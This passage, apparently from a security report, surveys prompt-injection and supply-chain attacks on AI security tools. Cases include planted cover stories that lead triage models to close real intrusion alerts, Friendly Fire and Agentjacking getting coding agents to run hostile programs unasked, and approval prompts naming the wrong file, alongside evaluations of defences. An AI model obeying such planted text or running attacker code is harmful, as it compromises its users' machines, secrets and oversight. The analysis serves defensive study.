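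The experiment also included a simulated analyst, a program with fixed rules based on earlier research into prompt injection, so that others could rerun the experiment without paying for a model. The simulator predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended classifier, but in tests with a real model they hid none. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the real results for labels (0.22) and moderately for summaries (0.42) and responses (0.47). In the earlier research, models often obeyed direct overrides. Developers have since trained models to resist this well-known wording, so a simulator based on old results is likely to overestimate the success of old attacks and underestimate that of newer ones.

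The experiment has the same limitation. It tested one small model, already old in 2026, on artificial logs. Real logging software cuts off and rewrites text, which could weaken an injection or strengthen it. The model had no tools, so it couldn't check claims. The attacker couldn't see the model's answers and use them to improve the injection's wording.

### Newer models and cover stories

Later work fills some of these gaps, though the results differ widely. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them poisoned. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, leak information or take over the output. Without added defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that split an instruction across several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter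 that checks one entry at a time misses these attacks, because only the model reads the pieces together. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that fixed phrases almost always failed. It simulated a large company's network, including harmless activity that resembles an attack, and had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, decide which alerts to close. Instructions planted in the attacker's fields led flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 none. One likely reason this result differs from the 83.4% figure is that Canale's prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, whereas the 83.4% figure comes from undefended systems. The models and tasks also differed.

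Canale then tried an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence it faces. Another model repeatedly wrote text for the fields the attacker controlled. Its only feedback after each attempt was whether the analyst model had closed the case.

| Model | Cases tested | Closed without any injected text | Closed after one attempt | Closed after further attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 46 | 19 | 6 of the other 27 | 15 of 27 within eight |
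| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 4 of the other 24 | 4 of 24 within four |

The successful texts were cover stories. One was a program name changed to suggest that engineers had authorised a debugging session, and others cited a maintenance ticket. None of them contained commands, so instructing the model to ignore commands in the data did not help. The model had to decide whether the story was true, which is a large part of an analyst's job.

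The ambiguity of the activity probably matters a great deal, because a cover story can more easily change a decision that was already close. Pandey and Bhujang's attacks mostly had obvious signatures, while many of Canale's were things engineers also do for good reasons, such as using emergency access. In a separate run where nobody tried to mislead them, the two Gemini models left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks with no open alert. The Watchtower model hardly ever made such mistakes when the injected text was useless. Gemini 4 resisted better than the smaller model, but the two results aren't fully comparable because Canale's budget ran out after 28 cases and four attempts.

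This test gives the attacker an advantage, because an outside attacker would rarely see the SOC's verdict. However, they could rehearse on a different model. Canale replayed the texts written against the Gemini models on a small model trained for triage. The small model closed 5 of 34 cases without injection and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of those texts. Guessing is also likely to draw attention, since more than 80% of the adaptive attempts led the Gemini models to call the case malicious.

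An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs every alert about the intrusion to be closed, whereas one who wants to steal data needs only one success. If each alert had an independent 68% chance of being hidden, the highest rate for labels in the Watchtower experiment, all ten alerts from one intrusion would be hidden only about 2% of the time. The chances may not be independent, since a false explanation that works on one alert may work on others, and a single poisoned entry could distort a summary of the whole batch. The calculation is still a reason for a SOC to avoid letting one verdict settle an entire incident.

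Canale's complete system shows this effect. It raises alerts on several connected accounts and machines for each attack, and fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to people whatever the model concludes. In three simulated runs, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25, even though it wrongly closed many individual alerts. An adaptive attacker tried to hide seven of these attacks and twice got an alert closed, but each time another alert about the same attack remained open. In three fresh runs without an adaptive attacker, Gemini 4 hid 4 of the 23 attacks for which it decided whether analysts would be alerted. The system reduces the risk, but seven targeted attacks in a simulated company are not much evidence of how it would do against a determined opponent.

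### Poisoned threat feeds

Outside text in an alert can also come from threat-intelligence feeds. Security teams subscribe to these feeds, which list and describe suspicious addresses, files and websites. When an address in an alert matches an entry, the SIEM can attach the description before the model sees the alert. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to abuse this. An attacker could submit an entry to a feed that accepts public contributions and hide instructions in its description. They could also break into the feed provider, or intercept a badly protected connection, and alter the data before it reaches the SIEM.

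The planted text then sits in someone else's database until an ordinary event triggers a lookup. The attacker can plant it without contacting the victim, and one entry could reach every organisation that uses the feed, whereas a log injection normally affects only the organisation that received the request. The text may also seem more credible because it comes from a source the SOC chose to consult. However, a feed provider can check contributions before publishing them, while a server has to log whatever arrives.

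A poisoned feed can cause harm even if it contains no instructions. If it lists a hostile address as safe, a model may close the alert despite correctly ignoring every command in the data. If it lists a harmless address as hostile, an automated system might block a customer or supplier. Filters that look for injected instructions won't detect either error. Comparing several feeds would help, provided they don't copy from one another.

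### A filter in the SIEM and a check by the model

Gazani and colleagues propose a neurosymbolic defence, which combines fixed rules with a neural network. The rules run inside Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, as soon as a log arrives. They check for known injection phrases, encoded text and excessive length, then move the suspicious text into a separate field, shorten it and replace the dangerous parts with neutral markers. The rest of the alert continues as normal. The rules take little computing time, so they can handle far more logs than a language model could.

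The second layer uses NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit, to check the main model's inputs and outputs. Before the model analyses an alert, an input check prompts it to determine whether the alert contains instructions aimed at an AI. Afterwards, an output check tests whether the response has the right format and proposes one of four permitted actions: block an address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing. If either check fails, the software returns a safe default response and records the attempt in the SIEM, so analysts can see that someone is targeting their AI.

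The researchers tested the design with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on alerts containing 20 injections. Eight were meant to override the model's instructions, three to make it play a role, six to misuse its tools, and three to extract data. The fixed rules caught 3 of the 20, and the model's checks caught 18. One override injection and one tool-misuse injection got through. With so few injections, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

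The figures also suggest that the first layer, the rules, stopped no attacks that the second layer, the model, would have missed. Two attacks got past the whole system and the model missed two, so the three that the rules caught were apparently among the 18 that the model would have caught. This is the overlap problem from the previous section, where a second defence mostly stops attacks that the first would also stop. The rules may still be worth having, because in a separate demonstration they neutralised a failed login padded with a huge amount of random text, which could otherwise have filled the model's context.

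The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. Judging by their descriptions, most of the 20 were commands, and none was a cover story like those that worked on Canale's models. The output check wouldn't reliably catch a successful cover story. If a false explanation leads the model to do nothing about a real intrusion or to block the wrong address, the response still has the right format and proposes a permitted action. The researchers put all the injections in log fields, so they didn't test a poisoned feed. They also didn't report how often the system blocked harmless alerts. They acknowledge that the system checks each alert separately, so it could miss an attack that builds up over several.

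Commercial filters can also miss injections in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) placed 32 injections in realistic cloud logs, mainly to test whether agents would run the commands in them. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 and Google's detected none, yet both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. According to Shah, the filters missed the injections because developers train them on blunt instructions, while timestamps, error codes and references to procedures make an injection look like routine technical text.

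### Tracking who wrote each field

Another approach is to track where each piece of text came from. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend separating the facts that a cloud provider establishes from the values that a user supplies. The software would shorten the user's values, mark them clearly as data and never rely on them to link events. Their prototype follows only the last of these rules, and they consider the rest essential before anyone uses such a system in practice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted monitoring data led agents that run computer systems to compromise those systems. A filter that took account of the data's structure blocked those attacks without affecting normal work.

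Labels alone are a weak form of this defence, since forged structure still misled 75% of the Watchtower summaries when tags surrounded each field. Pandey and Bhujang advise developers to make the model cite the fields that support any benign verdict, and to let it recommend inaction only when software can check the evidence. This could also help against cover stories. If a program's name mentions a maintenance ticket, the software can look for that ticket in the organisation's records and check its date and the machines it covers. If the cover story is that a colleague approved the work by phone, the software has no record to check, so a person would have to ask the colleague.

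## Turning code reviewers and testing agents against their users

A triage assistant that can only write reports will write a wrong one if a cover story misleads it, but an analyst may still catch the mistake. A security agent that can run commands acts on its own conclusions, so if it mistakes a stranger's program for a harmless part of the job, it runs the program, usually with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. On a developer's machine, those permissions often cover private source code, stored passwords for cloud services, and the ability to publish software to customers.

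Security agents run commands for good reasons. A code reviewer can run a project's tests to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and a penetration tester has to attempt a break-in to show that one is possible. But both work on material from people who may be hostile. An attacker who gets either agent to run a program of the attacker's choice gains remote code execution, the ability to run programs on someone else's machine, without finding a bug in the agent's software.

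### Friendly Fire

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated such an attack, which they call Friendly Fire, in the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents*, published on 8 July 2026. They took geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files to a local copy, including a hostile program. Then they asked a coding agent to test the library's security. Planted documentation made running the hostile program look like part of the review, and the agent ran it without asking the user.

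The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products were in their stock configuration, without plugins or MCP servers, and in a mode that reduces interruptions by having an AI classifier approve the commands it rates as safe. The user sees only the ones it flags as risky. Anthropic calls this auto mode and OpenAI calls it auto-review. In July, users had to switch these modes on, as The Hacker News pointed out. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so many people may use it without having chosen it.

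Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the planted files were not part of the published library but ran the program anyway. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the code contained any prompt injections, and neither model found them, so a user who asked the same question would have been falsely reassured.

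In an earlier, cruder attempt, the maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing tool, planted an instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. This fits the pattern in alert triage, where blunt commands mostly failed and plausible explanations worked.

AI Now Institute researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't give the number of attempts or a success rate for any model. The attack might work nine times in ten or one time in ten, and Opus 4.8 might have resisted it much better than Sonnet 4.6 did. The researchers also report no control runs, such as leaving the hostile program in place without the documentation and counting how often an agent ran it, or repeating the review with a person approving each command. A single success proves the attack is possible, but a company deciding whether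 to use these agents would want to know how likely it is.

Milanov and Khlaaf ended the demonstration once the hostile program ran, without trying to gain higher privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News knew of no real attacker using the method. A real attacker would also have to get the agent to examine the altered library, for example by compromising a package that many developers download. Some companies fetch software updates automatically. If they added an agent to check each update for tampering, the check could trigger the attack with nobody watching.

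### The dispute over critical systems

The AI Now Institute concludes that AI agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work, including cyber defence. Its researchers argue that better models won't solve the problem, because language models can't reliably separate untrusted data from instructions. They expect that limiting what an agent can reach would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, and say that restricting its ability to run commands often means losing useful automation. They don't trust human approval either, because tired people approve things without reading them and non-experts may not recognise an attack.

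Anthropic's own data give some support to the point about approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests and became less attentive as the requests piled up. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

The institute's advice goes well beyond what Friendly Fire tested. The institute recommends against giving untrusted data to an agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, which follows from the experiment. But it also recommends against giving untrusted data to an agent whose output is used to make security decisions. A security review always informs such decisions, so the advice would rule out even an agent that can only read code, as well as the university's Companion. The triage experiments give separate reasons to worry about such systems, but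 a read-only reviewer that misses an attack leaves its user no worse off than they would be with no review, as long as nobody skips another check because of it.

The researchers also argue that AI's value to attackers is unproven, so defenders have no pressing need to accept these risks. That is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. If attackers can use capable agents, keeping such agents from defenders also does harm, and the case for a ban depends on how much.

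Friendly Fire falls outside both companies' policies for reporting security flaws, but Milanov and Khlaaf told them about it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that no model update will remove the weakness but rejects the conclusion about defensive work. He blames a common set-up in which a single process reads untrusted data, runs commands and reaches sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He recommends separating those powers, which is close to Meta's Rule of Two.

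Anthropic has since published evidence that auto mode resists injection. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. In the result Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison writes that he would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem.

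Sonnet 5 is also one of the models that Friendly Fire hijacked, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Milanov and Khlaaf needed one attack that worked, while Trajectory Labs measured how often a collection of attacks worked. Anthropic may also have changed the product between the two tests. Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios doesn't rule them out, either. If attacks worked in 4% of comparable scenarios, a sample of 72 would still include no successes about one time in twenty.

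In late August, Willison (2026) described a further test in which harmful code ran under auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agreed with the tester that unattended agents are safe only inside a sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach.

Anthropic makes a similar case for containment. It accepts that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks, and says it has put most of its engineering effort in this area into limiting what agents can reach. The Hacker News reports that the Friendly Fire test had no sandbox between the agent and the host machine, so the test doesn't show how well one would have worked.

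Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes have flaws too. They cite two 2026 entries in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, both for the sandbox in Claude Code. Hostile code running inside a sandbox could detect which kind it is in, then use a similar flaw to get out. They didn't attempt this step. Their answer shows that a sandbox can fail, but an attacker would still need a second, unpatched flaw. A sandbox is probably enough protection for a programmer who reviews a library on a disposable machine with no passwords on it, but it may not be enough for the control system of a power station.

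### Testing agents on hostile servers

A penetration-testing agent faces a more direct version of the same problem, because it connects to machines that someone else controls and uses their replies to decide what to do next. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this with CAI, an open-source framework for such agents. They set up a web server and planted text in its pages. In their main demonstration, the agent took the text as evidence of a vulnerability in the server and prepared to exploit it. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran its next command, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. In another attack, the agent sent its own settings to the server, including an access key for a paid AI service.

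Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. They reported a success rate of 100%, meaning that every variant worked at least once, while 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded. The per-attempt rate ranged from 70% to 100% across seven types of attack, and a successful attack took about 20 seconds on average. It isn't entirely clear what the 91% measures, because the researchers call the tested system unprotected but also say that every variant got past the guardrails CAI had at the time.

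They then built a defence with four layers:

- The agent works inside a container, a form of sandbox.
- A filter searches web responses for signs of injection and labels them as outside data.
- Another filter stops the agent from saving scripts that contain certain disguised commands.
- Fixed patterns and a language model check what goes into and comes out of the agent.

With this defence in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the checks added only about 12 milliseconds of delay. But the researchers designed it around these 14 attacks, and one filter looks for wording that several of the attacks used. They did not report testing it against attacks adapted to the defence. They call the defence fragile and expect new model abilities to create ways around it. They claim a false-alarm rate below 0.1% but do not describe how they tested this. False alarms matter a great deal here because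 much of what a penetration tester legitimately handles looks like an attack.

Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works at Oracle, discovered and reported the flaw. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so the attack results are fairly credible. It has more reason to present its repair as complete, so an independent test of the defence would be more convincing than its own. They tested only CAI, so their conclusion that current security agents in general are unsafe without extra defences went further than their data, although Friendly Fire later gave it some support.

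### Fake error reports

An attacker can turn an agent against its user without putting anything in the code that the agent reviews or on a server that it tests. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the browser sends Sentry a report using a key in the page's code. The key is public by design, so anyone can use it to send a report.

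In the attack, which Tenet calls Agentjacking, the attacker sends a false error report containing what looks like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. When a developer later asks an AI agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through MCP and follows the advice, which makes it run the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken into anything. Tenet argues that ordinary security software misses the attack because somebody authorised every step. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, since it had permission to overwrite the billing file.

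Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys could be used to submit a false report, but only those that also let an agent read their error reports and run commands are at risk from this attack. In tests, more than 100 agents acted on the planted errors, at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives the same figure for Claude Code alone, so the figure shouldn't be used to compare products. Muncaster also reports that agents ran the code even when instructed in their prompts to ignore untrusted data.

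Callahan reports that, according to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem on 3 June but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter instead, but Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that it blocked only the text Tenet had used in its test. According to CPO Magazine, Sentry recommends middleware, which is software that checks what passes between a service and the agent.

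Sentry's position has some merit. Errors happen in strangers' browsers, so a service that collects them has to accept reports from strangers, and the customer's agent is the one that treats a report as a command. Sentry could separate its own advice from a report's text more clearly, but similar labels gave only limited protection in the triage experiments.

Tenet blames the models' inability to separate data from instructions, and says the attack can now be caught only where the agent runs. This conclusion suits Tenet's business of securing AI agents, though the failure of prompts and filters supports it somewhat. Tenet released free protective settings for Claude Code and Cursor. As Forkast notes, these reduce the damage an injection can do but don't prevent it, and nobody assigned the attack a CVE because no single product has a bug to patch.

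### Approval requests that name the wrong file

*GhostApproval*, which the cloud-security company Wiz published on the same day as Friendly Fire, concerns flaws that vendors could patch. The attack uses symbolic links, a decades-old feature of Unix systems that makes one file name lead to another file. A hostile project can include a link that looks like an ordinary settings file but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in. If the project's set-up instructions include a change to the settings file, an agent that follows them changes the sensitive file instead. The attacker may then be able to log in and run programs.

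Wiz found variations of this flaw in all six coding assistants it tested. The assistants differed in what they showed the user before the change took effect.

| Tool | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed, with a CVE rated high severity |
| Claude Code | A request naming only the harmless file | Rejected the report, but later versions warn the user |
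| Augment | No request at all | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Cursor | The proposed change, under the harmless name | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Google Antigravity | A request naming only the harmless file | Fixed, CVE under consideration |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the file as a link to a sensitive one, but the approval request shown to the user named only the harmless file. The failure occurred between the model and the approval request, so a test of the model alone would miss it.

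Anthropic first told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of dangers a product is meant to resist. It reasoned that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when they started Claude Code, and had then approved the change. Wiz countered that approval means little when the request names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument on this point, because even a careful user could not have learned the real destination from the request. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the same behaviour as a flaw.

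The two companies also disagree about when the problem ended. Anthropic said in July that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says the warning appears only from version 2.1.173 onwards. Both could be right if the first warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested, but neither company has said so.

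Anthropic's original reasoning is even less suitable for security reviews. People can reasonably say they trust a folder containing their own project, but someone checking a stranger's library for hostile code doesn't yet know whether to trust it and has to tell the product whether they do before the review begins.

### What patches fixed and what they left

The GhostApproval fixes work because software can determine exactly which file a change will affect. Before changing a file, it can follow the link to its real destination, show that destination to the user and wait for an answer. No language model has to judge anyone's intentions, so an attacker gains nothing from better wording. After the fix, though, the agent still reads a stranger's set-up instructions and may follow them. An attacker can ask for a harmful change to a file that the approval request names correctly, and a user who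 approves almost everything may approve that too.

Milanov and Khlaaf note that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks that used configuration files to control Claude Code. Friendly Fire instead used ordinary documentation, which a code reviewer can't refuse to read. Updating Claude Code or Codex isn't a reliable fix, because the versions in the experiment are just the ones the researchers happened to test. To decide whether a program is a legitimate part of a security review, the agent has to infer who wrote it and why, using files that the attacker may have supplied.

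Filters such as Sentry's and some of CAI's also follow exact rules, but these rules match the wording of known attacks rather than the harm they cause, so an attacker can do the same harm with different wording. A designer can do better with rules that software can check without judging intent. For example, a company could forbid its agents to run anything from an outside library on a machine that holds credentials, however convincing the library's documentation is. Agents would then have to confirm suspected flaws on a separate machine, which takes longer to set up.

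The Hacker News suggests that companies that keep running these agents on ordinary machines watch for programs an agent ran only because of instructions in a project's documentation. That rule would have caught Friendly Fire, but it would also raise alerts for many harmless projects, because developers normally explain how to run the tests in the documentation.

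## Weaknesses in the software and hardware around the model

Most attacks on triage assistants and coding agents get a model to believe or obey something. An attacker who finds an ordinary flaw in the surrounding software may be able to skip that step. For example, the model's resistance to prompt injection hardly matters if an attacker can run programs on the machine that stores the assistant's passwords.

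What an attacker gains depends on which layer has the flaw.

| Layer | What it does | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Runs the agent's loop and connects it to tools | Control of the machine, with the permissions of whoever started the framework |
| Connector, such as an MCP server | Passes requests to a database, website or other service | Whatever the connector can reach, sometimes including internal services |
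| Database | Stores documents for the model to consult | Confidential records, or a way to plant false ones |
| Package | Supplies ready-made code | Code running inside the system, where it can copy queries and passwords |
| Build system | Automatically tests, packages and publishes software | A way to send altered software to everyone who installs it |
| Accelerators (chips that run models) and memory chips | Process and hold the model's data | A view of the model or its queries, or a way to alter them |

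### How opening a web page can start a program

AutoGen Studio is a Microsoft tool for building and trying out agents on a developer's own computer. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack, disclosed in June and named AutoJack, in which a hostile web page uses the developer's agent to run programs on that computer. Studio had a service that started MCP servers, which are ordinary programs, and three weaknesses let a web page misuse it:

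- The service refused connections from outside websites but trusted anything that seemed to come from the developer's own machine, which is where the agent's browser runs.
- Studio's login check skipped MCP connections, because the design left that check to the MCP service. The service never did it, so turning on logins didn't help.
- The service ran whatever program the connection request named, without checking that it was an MCP server.

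Microsoft's researchers built a simple agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. When the agent opened it, a script on the page connected to Studio, and Studio started the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have used the same method to start a harmful program.

The model only requested a page. It didn't need to follow a planted instruction or choose a dangerous tool, so a test of whether it refuses harmful commands would not have revealed the flaw. The request led to code execution because the framework let the page reach a service that starts programs. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool parameter that the model's output can influence as attacker-controlled. Its injection filter might catch text that lures an agent to a hostile page, but it can't stop the script that runs once the page is open.

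Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness seems incomplete because it doesn't make clear why the agent's browser passed the check. A browser normally reports which site a script came from, even if it runs on the same machine as the service. An agent that can run its own code could pass the check more easily, because that code can report any site as its origin.

The maintainers fixed the other two weaknesses. A connection request now carries only a random identifier, which Studio matches to program details it has already stored, and MCP connections go through the login check. Like the GhostApproval fixes, these rely on facts that software can check exactly. Few people were at risk, because the vulnerable service never appeared in a packaged release and reached only developers who built Studio from its source code during a certain period. Similar weaknesses could easily recur, though, because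 many developer tools trust connections from the same machine.

### Flaws in MCP servers

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes an MCP server with two tools. One writes files, and the other runs commands but rejects any request that contains certain dangerous words. An attacker can use the first tool to save a forbidden command in a file, then ask the second tool to run the file. The second tool accepts because the request itself contains no forbidden word. Ordinary code analysis would miss this flaw because neither tool's code calls the other, and they are connected only when a model or user calls one after the other.

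The researchers built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, to find such combinations. A language model locates the code behind each tool and suggests how one tool's results could affect another. Fixed rules then discard suggestions that don't fit the structure of the code. Across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, the scanner produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of which involved a chain of tools.

Zha and colleagues checked 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers by trying to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment. They confirmed 124 of them (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains. When they ran only the final tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains, the harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the combination of tools caused it.

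These results don't show how common real vulnerabilities are. Chains made up 13% of the checked reports but 31% of the full set, so the sample may not be representative, and 20 chains are too few for a precise estimate. The 83% figure also doesn't account for flaws the scanner missed. Even a confirmed flaw may be hard for an outsider to exploit. A tool that runs commands for its owner on a private machine is dangerous mainly if an outsider can influence the calls, for example through prompt injection.

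*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms for another scanner, tested on 260 servers that the researchers already knew to be vulnerable or not. The scanner missed 10 of the 130 vulnerable servers (7.7%) because they had types of flaw that it didn't look for. It raised no false alarms on the other 130, which is a strong result, but a scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate would have about a 7% chance of doing the same. The researchers then scanned 39,884 code repositories, where a 2% rate could produce almost 800 false alarms.

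Scans of source code can't show which servers people run or how they configure them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) instead looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach, confirmed 640 of them in July 2026 and tested 414. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including some that gave access to databases or internal cloud services. One server can have several flaws, so the share of servers that were vulnerable may be lower than 16%. The sample was also non-random, and small compared with the more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had identified by May.

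Of the servers Padilla tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting programs limited access to an account. Some may not need it, because they offer only public information or use another kind of key. More worryingly, Padilla counted, on the confirmed servers, 687 tools that could run system commands with no access controls.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, and took this as a sign that developers deploy them without security review. Temporary outages and short-lived test servers could also explain this figure.

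### How a security scanner spread malware

Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security, is a conventional program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it inside their build systems. In March 2026, attackers modified it to steal passwords. They then apparently used a stolen password to infect LiteLLM, a library that connects AI applications to models from many companies.

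Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the break-in to late February, when attackers took an access token from a misconfigured build process. Trivy's team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so companies that requested a specific older version received malicious code. The code stole passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

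Outside investigators disagree about how the attack began. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) concludes that a GitHub user probably stole the token on 27 February and that a campaign called hackerbot-claw tested it the next day. StepSecurity (2026) attributes the theft itself to hackerbot-claw, which it describes as an autonomous bot, so it is unclear whether an autonomous program carried out the first step.

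On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give three reasons why the Trivy attack could reach the company they run: LiteLLM's build system installed the Trivy scanner without fixing its version, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner needed only to read code but could also read the passwords, which is a clear failure of least privilege.

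The evidence for this sequence is good, though not conclusive. Dholakia and Jaff describe the link to Trivy as their current understanding. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states it as fact, but PyPI worked with LiteLLM on the response and may have relied on the same evidence. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers seem to have uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The malicious code never entered LiteLLM's main source code, so a review of that code would not have found it.

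LiteLLM and PyPI also disagree about whether the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, as LiteLLM says, or 2 hours 32 minutes, as PyPI says. PyPI's download figures support the longer estimate. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every install were malicious. The number of victims is probably much lower than 119,000, because automated build systems can install the same package repeatedly.

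Some organisations may have installed LiteLLM without knowing it, since agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image was unaffected because it specified exact package versions.

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has "high confidence" that attackers used the Trivy compromise to obtain a cloud key belonging to the European Commission on 19 March. The attackers took about 92 GB of compressed data, including names and email addresses, relating to websites hosted for up to 71 clients. The Commission's security operations centre received its first alerts five days after the theft.

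Mercor confirmed a major data breach after the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Google's security company Mandiant estimated that the wider campaign affected more than 1,000 cloud software environments (cited in Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

To prevent similar attacks, Aqua recommends identifying each component by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, because attackers can change what a version label refers to. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases. This would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for less than three hours. Waiting might not have helped with Trivy's altered labels, because the attackers copied the dates and descriptions of the original versions.

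Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for vulnerabilities as well. They would then depend on a scanner such as Trivy, and would have good reason to run it where it can't read publishing passwords. LiteLLM has since moved to a build system with isolated environments.

### Attack chains that reach the hardware

In a 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues argue that combining attacks can reduce the access an attacker needs for each one. They describe four levels of access: remote use, control of privileged software, the ability to measure or disturb shared hardware through software, and physical access. They also map attacks to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques organised by stage.

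In the survey's main example, a remote user's prompt triggers a bug in a software library, and the bug makes the computer access the same rows of memory repeatedly. This causes electrical disturbance that can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If those rows hold part of the model, its answers may change, even though the attacker never had direct access to the hardware.

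In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues propose a method for finding such chains. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 CVEs in AI software, and an unstated number of hardware attacks. They classify each attack by which of five security properties it breaks:

- **Confidentiality:** the system doesn't reveal secrets, such as training data or private documents.
- **Integrity:** nobody tampers with its parts, its data or the connections between them.
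- **Safety:** it doesn't produce harmful or incorrect content.
- **Availability:** nobody stops or disrupts its parts.
- **Authorisation:** nobody gains access they shouldn't have.

*Cascade* also reduces the four levels of access to three types of attacker. A remote attacker can only send queries or add files. A privileged attacker controls some part of the system, such as its database or list of tools. A hardware attacker can observe or disturb the machines, sometimes physically. An attacker may gain more access during an attack, for example by exploiting a software flaw to become a privileged attacker.

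The method starts with a description of the system, the attacker's goal and the attacker's level of access. A language model outlines a sequence of attack types, then selects specific attacks that suit the system's parts. The software tests possible chains of attacks on the running system and tries alternatives until one succeeds or time runs out. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often this search succeeds across different systems, so the paper is better evidence that such chains exist than that the method finds them reliably.

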